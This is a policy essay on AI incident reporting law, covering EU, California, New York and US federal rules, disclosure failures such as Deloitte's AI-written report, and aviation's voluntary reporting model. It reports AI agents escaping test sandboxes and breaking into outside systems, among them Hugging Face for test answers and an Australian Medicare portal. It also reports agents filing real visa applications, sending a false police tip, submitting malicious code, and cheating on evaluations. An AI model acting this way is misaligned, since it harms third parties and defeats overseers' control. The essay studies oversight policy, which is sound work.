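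Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers send these reports to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for the reports and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

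"Undue delay" is vague, but the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. A first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
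| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

#### Whether the breach was a serious incident

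The Code includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident lists four harms and does not mention such breaches. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about what this means for the Hugging Face case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover it, because the breach caused none of the four harms. They add that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents only in non-binding guidance.

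The Act's wording seems to favour Fischer and Presta, unless a compromised server counts as serious harm to property. The dispute matters less for companies that have signed the Code, since they have accepted a deadline for reporting serious breaches. A developer that has not signed could argue that an identical break-in caused none of the Act's four harms, and not report it.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, though according to Fischer and Presta the office judged the disclosure insufficient. OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms this and adds that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow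 the rules, but the story acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI made both decisions under the same article of the law, and outsiders can't easily say whether either was wrong.

#### The exemption for research

A second dispute is about whether the AI Act applies, given where the incidents happened. The Act exempts research activities, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed its reach.

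If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, it weakens the reporting duty where that duty may matter most. Developers test models that are stronger than their public ones, often with fewer safeguards, to find out what the models can do. Exempting research is sensible when the effects stay inside the laboratory, since scientists shouldn't have to file a form whenever an experiment goes wrong. The case for an exemption is much weaker when a model being tested breaks into another company's systems.

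The Commission has not accepted that testing is out of its reach. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and asked for more in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a weakness in oversight that could exist without any incident.

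Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would get around the exemption. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. However, the Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

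### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own in 2026. In the first group, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Merken and Scarcella mention three companies, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents.

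Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. A developer could plausibly have described this as purely a set-up failure, since the models were attacking targets as instructed and the mistake was the open connection. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the deception category in SB 53 is an unlikely fit.

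In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This suggests that, at least in that scenario, correcting any false belief about the target would not have prevented the attack. The set-up still mattered, since the institute had left internet access on and the cyber safeguards off.

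Hoefer explains that the visa applications began when Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

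Here the model ignored the limits of its task, and the set-up gave it a broken practice form and access to the real one. The dates also point to a lapse in supervision, because the May applications were followed by more in August. Either nobody noticed the first ones in between, or someone noticed and left the set-up unchanged.

| Incident | The model | The test set-up | The people watching |
|---|---|---|---|
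| Hugging Face | Broke into a real company for test answers | Sandbox failed to hold the agents | OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face went public |
| Claude cybersecurity tests | Discounted evidence that targets were real | Connected to the internet by mistake | Nobody closed the connection in time |
| Visa applications | Moved from the practice form to the real one | Practice form broken, live site within reach | Same failure in May and August |
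| False police tip in Philadelphia | Sent the tip | Model could reach a real police department | About two months until detection |

One can find fault in all three columns in each case. If a reporting duty covered only faults in the model, a developer could argue that the real cause was a bad configuration, and if it covered only poor supervision, the developer could argue that the model was at fault. The developer would choose between these explanations in the first few days, when it knows least.

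California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines also don't limit how long a developer takes to detect an incident, because both start when the developer discovers one or has reason to believe one occurred. Anthropic took about two months to detect the police tip, yet it could have met California's deadline even if the tip had been a critical safety incident. A report that gave the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report itself would at least show when detection was slow.

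### The federal response in the United States

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, though other laws cover parts of the problem. Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But under these rules, if an agent steals customer records from a retailer, the retailer may have to notify its customers while the agent's developer may not have to report the theft to anyone.

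Criminal law fits poorly too. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires showing that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to prove when the AI system acted by itself.

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that demanded disclosure after the visa applications, also told developers to quickly repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. A demand not backed by a statute or stated penalties is probably hard to enforce in court, but companies that want good relations with the government have a reason to comply.

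The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance for incidents in training and evaluation. The guidance defines control incidents, in which an agent compromises its operator's controls without instruction, and control near misses, which are events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It also sets up channels for sharing both with the three agencies.

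The definition of a control incident fits the visa applications well, as Hoefer observes, and presumably also fits the Hugging Face breach. It is less certain that the definition fits the Claude cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had instructed those models to attack something, and its own misconfiguration had given them a way out, so one could argue that the models did not compromise a working control.

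The guidance also excludes cases caused primarily by an outsider's manipulation, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This distinction is useful to engineers, because defending a model against attackers differs from keeping it within its limits when no one is manipulating it. But it is less useful on the first day, when nobody may know whether an outsider was involved, so a developer would do better to report first and classify the event later. The guidance helps with that later work by recommending that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, and strengthen controls before running the system again.

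### Extending the duty to testing and internal use

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing matters because victims and outside researchers have uncovered some of these incidents, and a company that finds an AI agent intruding in its systems can't notify the developer if it doesn't know whose agent it is.

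Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what a government could learn from an event. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event would no longer have to involve either. They also want model theft covered even when it harms nobody.

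Requiring developers to report every near miss would produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test tasks a month and its agents try to get around a restriction in 1% of them. If every attempt counts as a near miss, the developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month, nearly all about behaviour that the test contained. Developers run tests to find such behaviour, and a duty to report all of it would give them a reason to test less.

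A narrower trigger could work like the American crash order, which depends on observable facts and does not require fault to be settled first. The developer would report whenever an agent in testing or internal use entered, altered or submitted something to a real outside system that its task was not meant to involve. Nobody would first have to decide whether the model was deceptive or the sandbox was badly built. All four incidents in the table would qualify, as would the malicious code in the British test, but the 1,000 contained attempts would not.

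This trigger could produce many minor reports, because a coding agent that works on the open internet every day may access the wrong website fairly often without consequence. A regulator would probably want those cases as quarterly totals. The trigger would also miss a model that disables its own monitoring without leaving the company's systems. The existing deception category is meant for that case, and it would work better without the requirement to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

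### Vague duties and confidential reports

Companies complained about vague definitions even before the 2026 incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the EU's definition of a serious incident because the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or loosely described. The RubyGems case suggests that the complaint is fair. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its sales should be able to tell whether it owes a report. That calls for a clearer trigger, but not necessarily a narrower one. For example, "the agent entered another company's system" covers more events than "materially increased catastrophic risk" and is much easier to apply.

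Developers also worry about duplicate rules. The alert on New York's law describes it as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. California and New York partly anticipated this. Each may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of its own, although developers would still have to send New York a copy of every report.

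Confidentiality is a more serious concern, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government. The state's yearly public report will contain only anonymised totals, but readers may well guess which company is involved because few companies train models this large.

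Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because a state office that receives a warning about national security often lacks the staff and authority to act on it. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. Under a reasonable compromise, authorities would receive the technical details, other developers would learn which control failed, and the public would get a summary once the weakness is fixed.

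OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face breach it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that the largest developers can accept a wider duty, but not that a small one could afford it. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

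Developers have largely decided for themselves when to disclose these incidents. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only after a newspaper asked. A wider version of SB 53 would not necessarily have helped those companies, because reports under it go to the state. Neither California's nor New York's reporting rules require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered.

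## When people are not told what they need to know

When OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, that was a transparency failure. So was the benefits office's failure to mention its fraud tool in its letters. The two cases have little else in common, and a rule that suits one may not suit the other. There are at least four ways in which people can lack information they need:

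- People affected by a decision don't learn that an AI system contributed to it.
- A deployer doesn't learn a system's limits or error rates.
- A developer conceals a failure or delays the news of it.
- Nobody kept the records needed to reconstruct an event.

### Undisclosed use

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published Deloitte's 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a professor there with a book that did not exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

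The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The firm acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. When the errors came to light, Deloitte apologised for poorly transcribed citations. It told the Department of Finance that AI had probably contributed to them and that the employment department knew the cause. The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it this, and demanded the last instalment back. Deloitte repaid the A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's original value.

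Paoli reports that the revised report disclosed the use of a generative AI system, but in its covering letter Deloitte describes this addition as a record of the *agreed* use of AI in the technical work. If that is all Deloitte added, readers of the revised report learned about the use the department had approved, but not about the use that probably caused the errors.

The case is an imperfect example of undisclosed use, because the uninformed person was a paying client who could demand a refund and so had much more leverage than a welfare recipient who loses a payment.

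The EU's main rule on disclosing AI use is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, developers must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. According to the European Commission, deployers must disclose emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and texts on matters of public interest published without human review or editorial control. The rule on texts would probably not cover a European version of the Deloitte report, because the consultants could say that they had reviewed the text, even if they had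 done so badly.

Article 50 wouldn't help the 190 households either. They never interact with the fraud tool, and a letter about one family's payments is not a publication on a matter of public interest. Article 26 fits them better because it requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, Article 86 also lets affected people ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. But a household that doesn't know about the tool has no reason to ask, so this right is of little use without the Article 26 notice. Both articles depend on the postponed high-risk rules, so the office may have until August 2030 to comply.

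### Limits that deployers never learn

A deployer can't judge how well its staff supervise a system without knowing how often the system is wrong. Suppose the developer of the fraud tool had told the benefits office that one flag in 50 was wrong, when the true figure was one in ten. The managers would have expected 40 wrong flags among the year's 2,000, instead of 200. They would have concluded that their caseworkers, who overturned 10 flags, had caught a quarter of the errors, which is poor but not alarming, when the true share was 5%.

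Some vendors advertised their legal research tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations, but Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such tools and found that they still hallucinated often. A vendor may have meant only that its links led to real cases, but a busy lawyer could easily have taken the claim as a reason not to check the answers.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" (RGPD, *Article 13*), including the level of accuracy that deployers can expect. This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). It would not normally cover a research tool for law firms, because the high-risk list includes AI that helps courts but not lawyers.

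Until Article 13 applies, a developer can benefit from not stating how well its system performs. A malfunction can be a failure to reach the performance the developer stated, and without a stated figure, a customer or an authority has much less to compare the results with. A reporting duty based on malfunctions therefore needs an effective disclosure duty as well.

#### Inadequate information in device law

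EU medical-device law deals with this problem more directly. Its definition of an incident, which the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes in a footnote, includes "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". Suppose software for reading brain scans works well on adults but was never tested on children, the manual doesn't say so, and the software misses a bleed in a six-year-old. The omission from the manual is enough to make this an incident, even if the software performed as designed.

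Under device law, the manufacturer has to report a case caused by missing information only if it is serious, meaning that it led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat. A badly written manual is not reportable on its own. This is sensible, because missing information can be the cause instead of a malfunction, but a report should still require actual or possible harm.

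The definition covers only what the manufacturer supplies, so it would not apply if the hospital received a complete manual and never showed it to the radiologists, or if nobody told the parents that software had read the scan. The Commission notes that definitions from other laws don't apply to the AI Act. A legislature could copy the clause into an AI law, but it would help deployers more than households.

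### News that arrives late

The Medicare breach is the best-documented recent case of late disclosure, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The government says the agent accessed no personal information. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

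| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 1 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 8 |

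OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach, but the company seems to have known about the breach for only about 29 of those days. The first 54 days look like an oversight lapse, since OpenAI was apparently not watching the agent closely enough to notice. After the email, the government took nine days to inform its own senior officials. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have affected only the roughly 29 days between discovery and the email.

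OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it waited for nearly 36 hours. It did mention that a model had found the weakness and read internal files. But officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days after the email, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Even a timely notice can be a transparency failure if it goes to the wrong place or doesn't contain enough detail to act on.

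The delay created its own risk, because the agency that could fix the weakness didn't know about it for about a month after OpenAI did. The agent had needed no account or password to get in, so anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have used it. That was arguably a hazard in the OECD's sense, even if nobody else found the weakness.

American rules on false statements don't address this kind of delay well. SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids the largest developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that says nothing for a month has made no false statement, though it might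 break the rule if it assured the public in that time that its controls had held. Even then, the statement would have to concern catastrophic risk or the framework, and a break-in at a statistics portal may be too minor to make it materially false.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has broader powers over deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella explain that it could use them against a company that misrepresents its systems' safety by concealing known security weaknesses. This comes closer to penalising a failure to disclose, but the agency would still have to learn of the weakness and show that the company had misled people about it.

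### Records that nobody kept

Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australian security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had not kept those records, perhaps nobody would have learned of it.

Information can also be missing without anyone hiding it, because it was never recorded. In its test-car programme, Uber kept no record of camera checks that found nothing wrong. An organisation without records can honestly say it knows of no other incidents, which makes this failure very hard to detect from outside.

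The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* notes. *Article 13* also requires developers to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. According to the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the changes that a developer must announce to the authority after a serious incident can include modified log files.

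These rules would preserve much of the technical evidence, but not necessarily the evidence about people. The fraud tool's log could record when it flagged a claim but not whether the caseworker opened the file before confirming the flag. Uber's missing records were also about supervision, so a log of the car's software would not have replaced them.

### Incident or breach of duty

A legislature can classify these failures as incidents and require reports of them, or it can treat them like late tax returns, as breaches of a duty that an authority can punish without recording them in an incident database.

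One reason to count transparency failures as incidents is that they hide other incidents. Suppose 10% of wronged households appeal if the letter doesn't mention the fraud tool, and 30% appeal if it does. Of the 190 households, 19 would appeal in the first case and 57 in the second. An authority that learned of wrong decisions only through appeals would see three times as many at the office that was open about its tool, and might conclude that this office was worse.

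A transparency failure can also do harm directly. A household that knows its case began with a software flag can ask a caseworker to read the file again, and might have its payments back in two weeks. If the letter leads it to believe that an official found evidence of fraud, it may spend three months collecting bank statements to disprove a suspicion that no official had. The wrong flag would have cost the household two weeks of payments anyway, but the letter caused the rest of the loss. The European Commission makes a related argument for regulating AI, saying that it is hard to assess whether an applicant for a public benefit was treated unfairly if nobody can find out why a system reached its decision.

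A missing sentence in a letter is unlikely by itself to qualify as a serious incident under the AI Act. One of the Act's four serious harms is an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, and the duty to tell people about AI-assisted decisions is arguably such an obligation. But the harm must result from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system, and the fraud tool did not write the letters. The Commission would also limit the fundamental-rights clause to large-scale infringements.

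The first argument against including these failures is that some have no clear date from which to count a 15-day deadline. The benefits office, for example, left the tool out of every letter it sent, and missing logs raise the same problem. The argument is weaker for the other cases, because Deloitte delivered its report on a known date and OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August.

Reporting each failure to inform someone could also produce too many reports. If an update removes the AI notice from a chatbot with a million daily users, the developer may fail to inform a million people a day without hurting any of them. One correction fixes all of these cases, and a regulator would learn little from a separate report on each.

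Existing enforcement also covers many of these failures. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Deloitte's client recovered part of its payment without any AI law. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. If an authority can already punish a failure, a second procedure may add only paperwork.

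The weakness of this argument is that enforcement starts only after somebody discovers the problem. The invented references in Deloitte's report were found because Rudge happened to know the professor's work well enough to doubt that the book existed. Fines and refunds also settle one case at a time, so they don't show whether many offices are making the same omission.

A reporting duty has much the same weakness, because a company that is deliberately hiding a failure won't report it. The duty is more useful when someone else discovers the problem, such as a deployer that learns its supplier knew the real error rate, or when the failure was careless and the company is willing to admit it.

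### Recording it as a contributing factor

A middle position avoids many of these problems. When an incident is reportable for other reasons, the reporter would record any transparency failure that contributed to it. A transparency failure would be reportable on its own only if it concealed a reportable event.

This gives a reasonable result for the Deloitte case. The invented references caused embarrassment and a refund, but no harm serious enough to require a report, so the undisclosed use of AI would not require one either. The chatbot without its notice would also still be handled through ordinary enforcement.

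Under the middle position, whether the delay in the Medicare case is reportable depends on the trigger for reporting. The breach does not seem to meet the definition of a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois, so under those laws the delay did not conceal a reportable incident. If developers had to report whenever an agent entered an outside system that its task was not meant to involve, both the breach and the delay would have been reportable. A legislature that chooses a narrow trigger therefore also excludes most transparency failures.

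The word "concealed" also needs care because it implies intent. OpenAI's decision to finish its investigation first may have been an honest misjudgment, and an authority could spend months trying to prove otherwise. It would be easier to ask whether the missing information prevented or delayed the discovery of a reportable event. The authority can answer that from the dates in the emails, without establishing a motive.

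Missing records need a separate rule, because nobody can prove that someone concealed a reportable event if those records would have been the evidence for it. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls by urgency, a caller suffers a permanent injury after waiting too long for an ambulance, and investigators find that the system stopped logging in March. Under Article 73, the developer must report such an injury once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it. Without logs, the developer may never establish this, so the missing records could excuse it from reporting.

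A better rule would require a report whenever an organisation investigates a suspected serious incident and can't establish what happened because records it was required to keep don't exist. This also gives the failure a date, the day investigators discover that the records are missing. Organisations could avoid the rule by not investigating, so it would work only alongside a duty to investigate suspected incidents.

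Under the middle position, the benefits office case would lead to one report about the 190 lost payments, with the letters listed as a contributing factor, if the lost payments were reportable. If the payments were not reportable, the letters would be left to whichever authority enforces Article 26, which would probably learn of them only through an audit or a complaint.

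## Who reports, how much, and with what protection

The benefits office is probably the only party that knows about both the fraud tool and the stopped payments, and reporting the case would expose the office's own mistakes. A legislature has to decide who must report such cases and how to get honest reports.

### Who can see each failure

Developers, deployers and affected people each see a different part of a failure.

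| Failure | Developer | Deployer | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Errors and outages in the logs | Strange or missing outputs | The result, but rarely the cause |
| Oversight lapse | Almost nothing | Staff rosters, review times, override counts | Nothing |
| Reliance failure | The output, but seldom the final decision | The output and the decision | Facts that may prove the decision wrong |
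| Transparency failure | What it told its customers | What its staff and letters said | Often not even that AI was involved |

A reporting duty that applies only to developers therefore misses most human failures. The fraud tool's developer might see from its log that the tool raised 2,000 flags in a year. But unless the office sent back its final decisions, the developer couldn't tell whether caseworkers caught 5% of the wrong flags or all of them.

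If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it may have no logs, because the model runs on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab about New York's new law. They argue that reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain, which would presumably include companies that adapt, host or use a model. They would also judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used to train it. That would cover a small company whose agent can move money between bank accounts. But autonomy is harder to measure than computing operations, so some companies would not know whether the duty applied to them.

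#### What the EU asks of deployers

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, warn of risks, and report any serious incident they identify, first to the developer. If they can't reach the developer, they take over its reporting duty under Article 73. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

This is better than relying on developers alone, but it doesn't expand the range of events that must be reported. If the 190 lost payments are not a serious incident for the developer, they aren't one for the office either. The word "identify" also favours a deployer that never looks for incidents. Telling the developer first lets it start fixing the system quickly, but also lets it influence how the deployer describes the event.

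A legislature could require a single report in two parts. The deployer would describe what happened to people and how its staff used the system, and the developer would add the technical cause. Each would send its part straight to the authority. The authority could work like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which, according to Wei and Heim, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. A hospital then wouldn't have to work out which of several regulators was responsible before it reported.

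### Incidents that automated monitors miss

Better logging will not remove the need for reports from people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The study compared hundreds of thousands of records of resolved or contained incidents in the generative-AI services, dated June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from the other services.

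Part of the difference is probably because the services were new, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of software. These monitors readily detect when a server stops responding, but they can miss a bad answer that arrives on time. Users often reported the bad answers, which made up most of the "invalid outputs" category, or 14.5% of the severe incidents in the sample. The other severe incidents were mainly slow services and failed deployments.

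Reports from people were also less likely to be false alarms, at 6.6% against 11.0% for the monitors. This is some evidence against the worry that human reports are mostly noise, although the people reporting included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Human reports took longer to resolve, and staff had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with about 9% of the automated ones.

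The study covers one company, whose monitors have probably improved since early 2024. It also mostly concerns broken services, not harm to people. The share of errors that only people can find may well be higher for wrong decisions about people, because a believable wrong answer doesn't trigger a technical alert.

### Mandatory, voluntary and public channels

Most people report a problem to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. A regulator that relies on public reports will hear about few incidents, so companies need complaint channels and a duty to pass on serious cases. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. California's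 SB 53 creates a public hotline, according to the published version of Wei and Heim's paper.

Where a reporting duty exists, it tends to supply most of the reports. Mandatory reports from manufacturers make up about 90% of those in the American medical-device database. A duty can also change behaviour. In one study, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used this gap to avoid reporting thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap.

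Voluntary reporting can capture incidents that mandatory rules leave out. In a hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where companies and whistleblowers could tell the US government about dangerous capabilities, accidents and security flaws. But voluntary reporting alone gives an incomplete picture. CSET found that its use in health care had led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare.

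CSET proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. One authority would set minimum requirements for all three, each sector would adapt them, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. In the benefits case, the office would be required to report, a caseworker could voluntarily report that she had three minutes per file, and a household could complain.

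Overlapping channels can produce several reports of the same event, but that is a small drawback if they catch more events. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife were reported to the regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

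It also matters who receives the reports. Companies fear fines, and a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that make it look as if it has failed. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

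The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to trust an agency with enforcement powers. It therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

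The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protections for people who report aviation safety problems to NASA. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA can use the strip to contact her with questions, then stamps it and sends it back without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything in the report that might identify her. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement, and it says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

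The returned strip is useful if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
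- She filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The protection has wide exceptions. If a report concerns a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached, so the protection is for people who disclose mistakes that ended safely. Even for them it is limited, because a formal finding against a pilot presumably rules out another waiver for the next five years.

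A pilot who reports a mistake gets protection if it is discovered, which is valuable because controllers and radar can reveal it. Immunity gives a caseworker who confirms a wrong flag less reason to report, since probably nobody will notice the error. A scheme for caseworkers would have to appeal more to their wish to get an unmanageable caseload fixed.

NASA also runs a version of its aviation reporting system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that the model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and because AI incidents occur in many industries. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist at AI companies. If an AI regulator worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with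 airlines, the relationship might also look like regulatory capture.

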